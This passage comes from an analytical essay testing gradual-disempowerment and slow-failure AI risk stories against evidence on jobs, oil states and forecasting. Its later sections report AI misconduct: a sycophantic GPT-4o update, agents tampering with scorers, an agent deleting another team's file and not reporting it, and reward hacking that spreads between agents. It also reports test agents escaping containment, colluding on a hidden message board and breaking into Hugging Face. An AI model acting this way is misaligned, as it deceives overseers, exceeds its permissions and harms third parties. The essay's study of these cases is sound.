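Another possible cause is over-hiring during the pandemic, which SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, lists alongside interest rates and remote work. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI did grow faster than in the least exposed, and was about 13 percentage points ahead at its peak in mid-2020. But that lead had disappeared by November 2022, and employment in the most exposed occupations then fell roughly 17 points behind. The end of a hiring boom would explain a return to normal, but not a further fall that lasted more than three years.

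Education is harder to rule out. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the pandemic disrupted schools and universities. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9. AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect rather than a misleading influence, and the payroll data can't show which it does.

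The gap may also be smaller nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration.

### Studies that found little or no effect

To look for disruption across the whole American economy, a team working with the Budget Lab at Yale tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*). The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT.

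This result and the payroll study can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those exposed workers comes to only about 1% of all jobs. The Yale team acknowledges that its method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

As Iscenko and Curto Millet report, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had essentially no effect on individuals' earnings or hours in Denmark. Employment of young workers had fallen there too, but a comparison of workplaces that did and didn't adopt AI indicated that AI wasn't the reason.

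### The newest results

Studies published since May 2026 have not settled the matter. In *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker used US government records and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the decline in these industries relative to others. The records aren't limited to one payroll company's clients, so one worry about the ADP data doesn't apply to them. But hiring fell immediately after the release, which again raises the objection that companies could hardly have reacted so fast.

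In June, Liberty Street Economics' *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) attributed 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. The same month, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, and a larger share to a general shortage of openings. The St. Louis Fed study counted job advertisements that listed AI skills, so it didn't measure whether AI was doing beginners' work.

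The St. Louis figures for recent graduates show how little such shares can mean. The graduates' unemployment rate rose by 1.98 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. The model attributes 2.20 points to the shortage of openings and 1.68 to AI skills, together almost twice the actual rise. Its total is close to the actual rise only because it also attributes a 1.60-point reduction to the contraction of manufacturing.

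Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, when they thought AI might first be common enough at work to have a visible effect. They found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking. However, their measure could miss a shortage of good first jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but waits tables counts as employed.

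Taken together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, probably since about 2024. Their estimates of the size of this effect differ, and none has so far found signs that the economy as a whole needs fewer workers.

### Designs that could isolate AI's effect

The payroll study compares groups exposed to AI with unexposed ones. This works only if the groups would have followed the same trend without AI, and software developers differ from builders in many other ways. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has a similar weakness, because a firm may adopt AI when it is already growing or planning cuts.

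A staggered introduction gives a better comparison. Suppose claimants win 40% of their benefit appeals in a country's north and 42% in its south. The north introduces an AI system, and two years later the win rates are 28% and 36%. The rate fell by 12 points in the north and 6 in the south, so the estimated effect of AI is a 6-point drop. If the south then introduces the same system and its rate starts falling faster too, coincidence is a less likely explanation. Economists used this method to study Facebook, which opened to one American college after another from 2004, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The method can mislead if the offices with the worst problems adopt AI first.

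The government can remove that problem by choosing at random which offices get the AI system. Offices with and without it should then differ only by chance in everything else, including the problems they already had.

Andrew Guess and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in 2023, run with the cooperation of Facebook's owner, Meta. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, they randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either to keep the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and ranks the posts, or to see the newest posts first.

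Facebook users with the newest-first feed saw about 15% more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, and they spent less time on the site. But the researchers found no significant change in how polarized these users were or how much they knew about politics.

This is good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on that person's politics. It is much weaker evidence about what ranking algorithms have done to a country. Suppose these algorithms have raised political hostility by 10 points. One point comes from what each person sees in their own feed, and the other 9 come from politicians and journalists learning to write angrier posts. Someone who switches to the newest-first feed is still exposed to those politicians and journalists. Both groups in the experiment therefore share the 9 points, and the difference between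 them is only 1 point. Three months is also too short to detect a change that takes years.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised another problem in 2024. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the group assigned the usual feed was seeing a modified version of it.

Studies of firms have the same difficulty measuring effects that spread. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Stevens finds that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor spending with about three cents of AI spending. But Stevens warns that this doesn't show a fall in total employment, because other firms may be hiring people to build and maintain AI systems. Researchers would have to assign AI to whole towns or countries at random to measure effects that spread through a society, and no government is likely to allow that for anything important.

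### When AI amplifies other causes

Defenders of the slow-failure stories can reply that it is a mistake to ask how much of a decline is due to AI alone. Christiano and Kulveit et al. expect AI to strengthen bad incentives that institutions already have, so AI and those incentives would cause the decline together.

Suppose some tax offices judge their staff by how many audits they complete, which is a bad target, and others judge them by how many errors they find. Some offices of each kind use AI. The table shows the number of unjustified audits per 10,000 residents:

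| | Sound target | Bad target |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 5 | 15 |
| AI | 5 | 45 |

In an office with both AI and the bad target, going back to clerks would prevent 30 of the 45 unjustified audits, and changing the target would prevent 40. Those numbers add up to 70, more than the total of 45, so defenders are right that AI has no single "share" of the harm. But everyone still has to say what would happen without AI, and here there would be 15 unjustified audits instead of 45.

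If AI amplifies an existing problem, it should also do more damage where that problem is worse. In the table, it adds 30 unjustified audits under the bad target and none under the sound one. If AI were a separate source of harm, it would add about as many under either target.

Testing this requires all four kinds of office. If every office had the bad target, researchers would see a rise from 15 to 45 but couldn't tell whether AI had amplified the target's effect or caused harm by itself. If every office used AI, they could measure what AI had added only by comparing the offices with their own past.

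The dispute over young workers comes close to a test of this kind, because firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, and the two may reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to AI grew more slowly whether or not people could do them from home, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But only two of the occupations that people can do from home are among the least exposed fifth, so the data provide little evidence about whether remote work and AI reinforce each other.

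To study AI's effect on democracy, researchers could compare countries whose courts were equally strong before some of their governments bought AI surveillance systems. If AI amplifies existing weaknesses, these systems should do the most damage where courts were already weak. AI's effect could still be hard to isolate, because a government that plans to weaken its courts may be more likely to buy the systems.

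The claim becomes untestable if its defenders don't name the old cause or measure it separately. They could then attribute any faster decline to AI amplifying that cause, and any slower decline to some other cause weakening. The claim also becomes much harder to test if most governments adopt similar systems within a few years, because few governments would be left for comparison.

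## Observations that would count against the stories

The table divides the gradual disempowerment argument into six links and gives one observation that would support each link and one that would weaken it. People can argue about the thresholds, as long as they settle them before the data come in.

| Link | Would support it | Would weaken it | Checkable by the end of 2031? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human work | Wages' share of US output falls ten points below its 2026 level | AI can do most office tasks, but wages keep their share | Yes |
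| Institutions need people less | Governments collect as much revenue as before, with far less of it from taxes on wages | Agencies that replaced staff with AI have to hire people back | Partly |
| Institutions then serve people less | Schools, clinics and courts get worse fastest where governments rely least on wage taxes | Services and civil rights hold up equally well there | In oil states, yes; for AI, only if governments already need people less |
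| Losses reinforce one another | Regions where AI cuts wages go on to lose influence over laws and budgets | Those regions win new protections | Yes, region by region |
| Correction fails | A government orders an AI system withdrawn, and its agencies can't or don't comply | The agencies withdraw it and keep working | Yes, in single cases |
| The loss is permanent | Attempts to restore human control fail for decades | A country that had lost control regains it | No |

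A ten-point fall in wages' share of output would be hard to dismiss, because Kulveit and colleagues report that labor has received around 60% of US output for over a century. If the share holds steady, a defender of the stories might answer that AI wasn't good enough yet. That answer is ruled out because the test in the table applies only if AI can do most office tasks. Slow adoption would then be the most likely explanation, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the result wouldn't show whether governments neglect people they no longer need.

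Kulveit and colleagues also make a prediction that researchers could check sooner. They expect companies and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as automation looks likely, before AI can do the work. Training budgets for the threatened occupations should therefore fall while experienced workers in them still have jobs. A fall would be weak support if people were training for other work instead, so researchers would have to count all training, not just courses in those occupations.

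A stable wage share would count against gradual disempowerment but not against Part I of Christiano's story, which is about proxies. Researchers could test Part I by comparing police crime figures with surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims. If the two diverge no faster in cities whose police use AI heavily than in other cities, that would be evidence against Part I.

### Governments that live on oil

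Researchers can already study what happens when a government needs its people less, because some countries' governments get most of their revenue from oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Oil production needs few workers and brings in so much money that the government can leave most residents untaxed. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as examples of governments that have become more independent of their citizens.

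Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He adjusted for income, religion, membership in the group of rich industrial countries, and each country's earlier level of democracy. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the gradual disempowerment argument because farming needs many workers.

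The estimated harm was much greater in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year. Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points within five years if income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil can tax lightly and buy support, they can pay for more police and soldiers, and oil-based growth may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Only the first directly concerns a government's need for its citizens' money.

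Countries that rely on oil also differ from others in many ways. A badly governed country, for example, may fail to develop other industries, which leaves oil as a larger part of its economy. Reliance on oil would then accompany autocracy without causing it. Ross himself reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

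Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies covered short periods and that lasting differences between countries could be mistaken for effects of oil. They assembled records going back to 1800 and found no evidence that oil or minerals make countries less democratic. Among 53 countries that relied on these resources, greater resource wealth accompanied less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

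Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed these data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before roughly 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross think this is why oil began to protect autocrats, though they concede they can't prove it.

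They also criticized Haber and Menaldo for comparing oil producers mainly with their own pasts. Oil producers did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but from 1980 to 2002, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

The history of oil profits suggests that researchers should watch government revenue more closely than AI's share of the economy. A country could produce a great deal with AI while its government still depended on taxes from workers.

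### Later studies of oil and democracy

The size of oil's effect on democracy is uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They think both figures are too low, because the model includes democracies as well as autocracies, and other studies have found no average effect on democracies.

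Most of these studies measure how much oil a country produces, although the theory is about where the government gets its money. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) tested the theory directly with better revenue data in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*. More non-tax revenue was consistently associated with less democracy, but evidence that higher taxes lead to more democracy was mixed. These results support the idea that non-tax revenue makes rulers less dependent on their citizens, but give less support to the idea that paying taxes gives citizens influence.

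Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil's harm to democracy is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some democracies elsewhere survive. They note that Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s. Ross's original results partly support this view, because his estimate of oil's effect shrank by about 60% when he controlled for whatever else was distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy and civil rights in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*.

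In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) still thought there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That is the best-supported version of the claim, although Smith and Waldner give good reasons to doubt that it holds everywhere. It falls far short of supporting gradual disempowerment, whose defenders also expect established democracies to stop serving their citizens.

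### Norway and Alaska

When Norway found large amounts of oil, it had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years and had a competent and largely uncorrupt civil service. It saved much of the money in a public fund and remained a democracy. But in Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports equaled about 13% of Norway's economy, compared with 46% of Kuwait's, and the Norwegian government still needed teachers, engineers and taxpayers. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can survive a very large windfall, but not what would happen if the government hardly needed its people.

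Alaska is a closer match in one respect, because it has no personal income tax. The web page *AI windfall* counts Alaska's Permanent Fund as a success because it uses oil royalties to pay every resident a yearly dividend. Kulveit and colleagues would be more cautious, since they warn that when people depend on payments from the state, the state gains economic leverage over them.

Later events give some support to both sides. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on the legislature's yearly budget. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. So residents had no secure right to the money, but they could still punish politicians who reduced it. Alaska is also under a federal government that taxes wages and protects voting rights, so it can't show how an independent government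 would behave.

### How far the comparison carries over

The comparison with oil probably understates what AI could do. Even the richest oil monarchy needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, rulers would lose more of their reasons to keep people content. Oil also runs out or becomes cheaper, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them.

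In other respects the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Many oil states were autocracies before they had oil revenue, whereas several of the countries that use AI most are old democracies. Oil revenue can go straight to a ruler through a state company, but AI profits go first to private companies, and the government gets a share only if a legislature taxes them. These companies could become an independent source of power, which could protect citizens if they restrained the government or leave citizens worse off if they worked with it.

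A less democratic government may still look after its people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Neither country is a democracy, so researchers who looked only at democracy would miss this difference.

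Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. If so, rulers who don't need people's taxes can still need their obedience. A defender of the stories could accept this and predict that welfare will fall where AI surveillance makes revolt hopeless. If welfare stays high in such countries for decades, the defender should give up the claim that governments serve only the people they need or fear.

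### Forecasting and persuasion

Critics should face the same standard. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, or at persuading people against their own interests, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a trained team of forecasters with fairly simple software can already get close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

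The main public test of forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. According to the research group Epoch AI, the questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some come from prediction markets and others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It grades forecasts by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.09.

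Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best models, after tests that included a model from October 2025. The gap equaled about a year of AI progress, and the institute estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results that fit a tie better than an AI lead.

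The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on later questions, and says these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares AI with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

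The questions from prediction markets have a further problem, because forecasters can see the market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Among those with enough results, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. An AI system and a person who both stay near the price will get similar scores, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence of how well either can forecast without it.

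Other evidence is mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, ordinary AI models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast in May 2026 but were still far behind the site's professional forecasters. The comparison excluded AI systems built specially for forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody had yet tested claims of parity with human forecasters rigorously enough to rule out chance or leaked answers.

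Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction had therefore not failed by the summer of 2026, but it looked much less likely to hold than a year earlier. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

In a 2025 experiment relevant to the prediction about persuasion, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders try to influence people taking an online quiz. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude persuaded people more often than the humans did, and the people it misled earned less money. This comes close to persuading people against their own interests. But the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and a small quiz bonus matters much less than someone's savings or vote. The result makes the prediction doubtful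 but doesn't refute it. The experiment also used a model far weaker than those of late 2026.

Both predictions could also be defended against contrary results, because Narayanan and Kapoor count skill with tools, including AI, as part of human ability. If a human team may consult the best AI forecaster, AI can rarely beat the team by much. A fair test would have to list in advance which tools the team may use.

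Even a clear failure might not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, since their thesis is mainly about the many steps between a capability and its effects. They say a disappointing AI release or a breakthrough shouldn't change how skeptical readers are of the thesis. But superhuman persuasion would weaken part of their case, because officials and voters are supposed to intervene at those steps and could do so less reliably if AI could talk them out of it.

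### Agreeing on indicators in advance

Outsiders, including the Golden Gate Institute for AI, have helped Narayanan and Kapoor look for indicators they can share with the *AI 2027* team. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini was also organizing a joint statement of what the two sides agree on. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They consider such abilities necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, so each warning would begin a test of whether institutions really slow AI down.

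These efforts mostly concern the speed of change. They could help decide between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the *AI 2027* team's, but they are less useful for testing slow-failure stories, because Kulveit and colleagues also allow for gradual change. An indicator can separate Kulveit and colleagues' view from Narayanan and Kapoor's only if the two groups expect different results at the same speed.

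Government orders to stop using AI could test these stories. Suppose that ten governments each order an agency to stop using an AI system it has relied on for at least five years. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect nearly all the agencies to comply within, say, two years while still providing services. Kulveit and colleagues should expect more failures among agencies that have lost the staff who could do the work. If nine agencies succeed, including the most dependent ones, defenders of the stories should become less confident that correction will fail. If only three succeed and the most dependent agencies all fail, critics should become less confident that people keep their points of control.

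Government revenue could provide another test. Taxes on company profits supplied about 12% of revenue in the average rich democracy in 2022. If AI raises that share above half in several democracies, defenders of the stories should predict that services and civil rights will get worse there than in similar countries that still rely on wage taxes. Ten years without such a difference would be strong evidence against the stories. Critics could agree that a large and lasting difference would count against their view, provided both sides had chosen the countries and measures before the revenue changed.

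For forecasting, the two sides could define "meaningfully outperform" as a Brier score at least 10% lower than a superforecaster team's on 500 new geopolitical questions. The team could use spreadsheets and search engines but no language models, and neither the team nor the AI would see market prices.

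## How the stories have fared since 2019

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* more than three years before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have fitted it to what chatbots later did. His expectations are therefore the fairest part of the slow-failure stories to check against events. Kulveit and colleagues published their argument only in 2025, and AI's effects on jobs are still too small to test it.

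An event counts as evidence for Christiano's story here only if the rival view, the normal technology thesis, made it less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor published that thesis in 2025, so the comparison is with what someone who thought of AI as an ordinary technology would have expected in 2019.

This rule excludes several of Christiano's successful predictions. He expected people to get richer for a while, and in most countries they have, but anyone who expected AI to resemble electricity also predicted that. He expected popular demands for reform to be poorly aimed. The votes against data centers partly fit this, though earlier machines provoked similar protests. He also expected countries that restrained AI to fall behind, but no major country has stopped developing it.

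### An update that flattered users

One pair of goals in *What failure looks like* is persuading someone, which is easy to measure, and helping them figure out what's true, which isn't. OpenAI encountered this difference in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

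Most of the results before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

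The case matches Part I closely. OpenAI optimized something it could measure, something it wasn't measuring got worse, and the company trusted the metric over the people who had sensed the problem. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behavior problems even when the numbers look good. The repair also fits Part I, because Christiano expected that, for a while, people would notice such failures and improve their proxies.

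But someone who saw AI as ordinary technology would have expected nearly the same. Television producers chased ratings long before chatbots existed, and companies often withdraw products that embarrass them. The case is stronger evidence against the view that capable AI would simply understand what people want.

The quick repair may also be too reassuring. Users could compare Friday's chatbot with Wednesday's. If OpenAI had made the same change in 20 small steps over two years, users might not have noticed it. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

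### Agents that cheat

Tests of AI agents measure more directly how often a system pursues a score instead of doing the job. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It includes a cheating test of 20 models, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

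The cheating rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range is more informative than either extreme because it suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

Christiano expected the gap between measured and unmeasured goals to widen as machine learning improved. If that were happening here, the newest models should cheat most, but several cheat very little. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect low cheating rates, because customers pay for agents they can rely on. The result counts slightly against Part I, but the evidence is thin because the tracker is too new to show a trend.

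Earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same problem in the leading developers' models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that the institute tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. AISI and Gray Swan used different tasks, so the drop from 14.1% to 0.8% may not be a real improvement.

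Agents that rarely cheat alone may also cheat more when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected." On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

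These experiments support Christiano's expectation that repairs will get harder. The result was less likely under the normal technology thesis, which relies on people catching and rejecting bad behavior. But Vaid created the conditions in which the cheating spread. A company might prevent much of it by keeping rejected work out of the record that other agents read.

### More code than software

Software development looks at first like a clear case of a measure rising much faster than the thing people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. The table shows the combined effect of all the tools they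 studied:

| Output | Compared with developers without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Excluding agents that work without supervision, coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 140%. The usual summary compares a 180% rise, which includes those agents, with a 30% rise in releases. This is slightly unfair because the researchers estimated no effect on releases for those agents, since they can't release software, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

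Even the extra releases may have done little for users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks rather than a bad measure. People still have to review code, test it and decide what to release. The researchers estimate that AI-written code is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If finished software depends equally on code and a fixed amount of human review, that elasticity means 2.8 times as much code would produce only 24% more software, and unlimited code would produce 26% more.

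Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption would lead us to expect this result, so the study slightly favors their account and gives Part I no support. A proxy failure requires someone to aim at the proxy, and the study doesn't show that managers rewarded developers for the amount of code they wrote. Researchers could look for a proxy failure by comparing teams whose managers count commits with teams whose managers count satisfied users. They would also need a better measure of quality, because Demirer and colleagues could only infer it from ratings and downloads.

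### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's employees hadn't directed this and didn't know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. Observers told Booth it was the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

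OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt investigate how the agents had behaved between July 7 and 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted answers to their own tasks or access to shared resources. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

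The agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, but apparently to score well on a test, so the incident looks more like an extreme proxy failure than influence-seeking. Christiano allowed for such mixed cases when he wrote that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

Such a visible incident fits badly with Part I, in which people may never agree that something has gone wrong. It fits Part II better, because Christiano expected AI systems to fail badly from time to time. But he also expected influence-seeking systems to look harmless early on, and an attack by 700 agents doesn't look harmless. The incident is therefore evidence for open failures and against patient influence-seekers, at least among these agents.

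It still passes the test better than anything else in the record. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard." Anyone who believed this should have been surprised when a leading AI company lost track of hundreds of its own agents for days.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that control was feasible and OpenAI neglected it. OpenAI's own report supports this reply. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring of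 the tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. If so, the incident is better evidence of how competition affects the people who should be controlling AI than of how hard AI is to control.

The break-in also supports the sudden-takeover story at least as well as the slow one, since the agents acted within days and without anyone's permission. It has almost no bearing on gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require misaligned AI.

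### Whether it served as a warning

The break-in looks like the medium-sized warning that Christiano thought might never come if people handled small failures well. OpenAI hadn't handled them well, so the break-in doesn't contradict him.

A month after the break-in, OpenAI said it was slowing the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It hadn't done this after the signals in May. This sequence fits Christiano's expectation that a strong response might have to wait for a clear warning. It also fits the history of many industries in which managers ignored engineers until an accident happened, so it doesn't distinguish his view from its rival.

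*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new and asks why this incident in particular got people's attention. If the reason was publicity more than danger, people could miss a more serious warning that gets little publicity.

It is unclear how much the response improved the models. In late September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model took unauthorized actions in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters designed to block such actions so it could see what the model would attempt. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Because the two results come from different models and tests, they don't show that OpenAI had solved the problem, but they also give no sign that the company had lost the ability to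 correct its systems.

### Failures that people caught

Critics can point to many more failures that people noticed and that did little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of the 3,607 reports as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they leave out failures that users never noticed.

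Christiano also predicted that companies would catch failures in the early years, and he didn't say how long those years would last. Companies' frequent success at correcting the problems they find is therefore only weak evidence against his view, though it would be strong evidence for his view if they were already failing to correct most of them.

The critics have a better argument in the spread of AI systems that follow instructions well. Christiano found it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default. But by late 2026 people were using AI agents widely, and nobody had shown that a widely used system was quietly working to gain power. The best agents completed more than 99% of Gray Swan's test runs without cheating.

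This was more likely on Narayanan and Kapoor's view than on Christiano's, so it is evidence against his, but only weak evidence, because a successful influence-seeker would also follow instructions and pass tests. Still, most ways for training to go wrong wouldn't produce such a disciplined system, so one would expect at least a few clumsy influence-seekers to have been detected.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts

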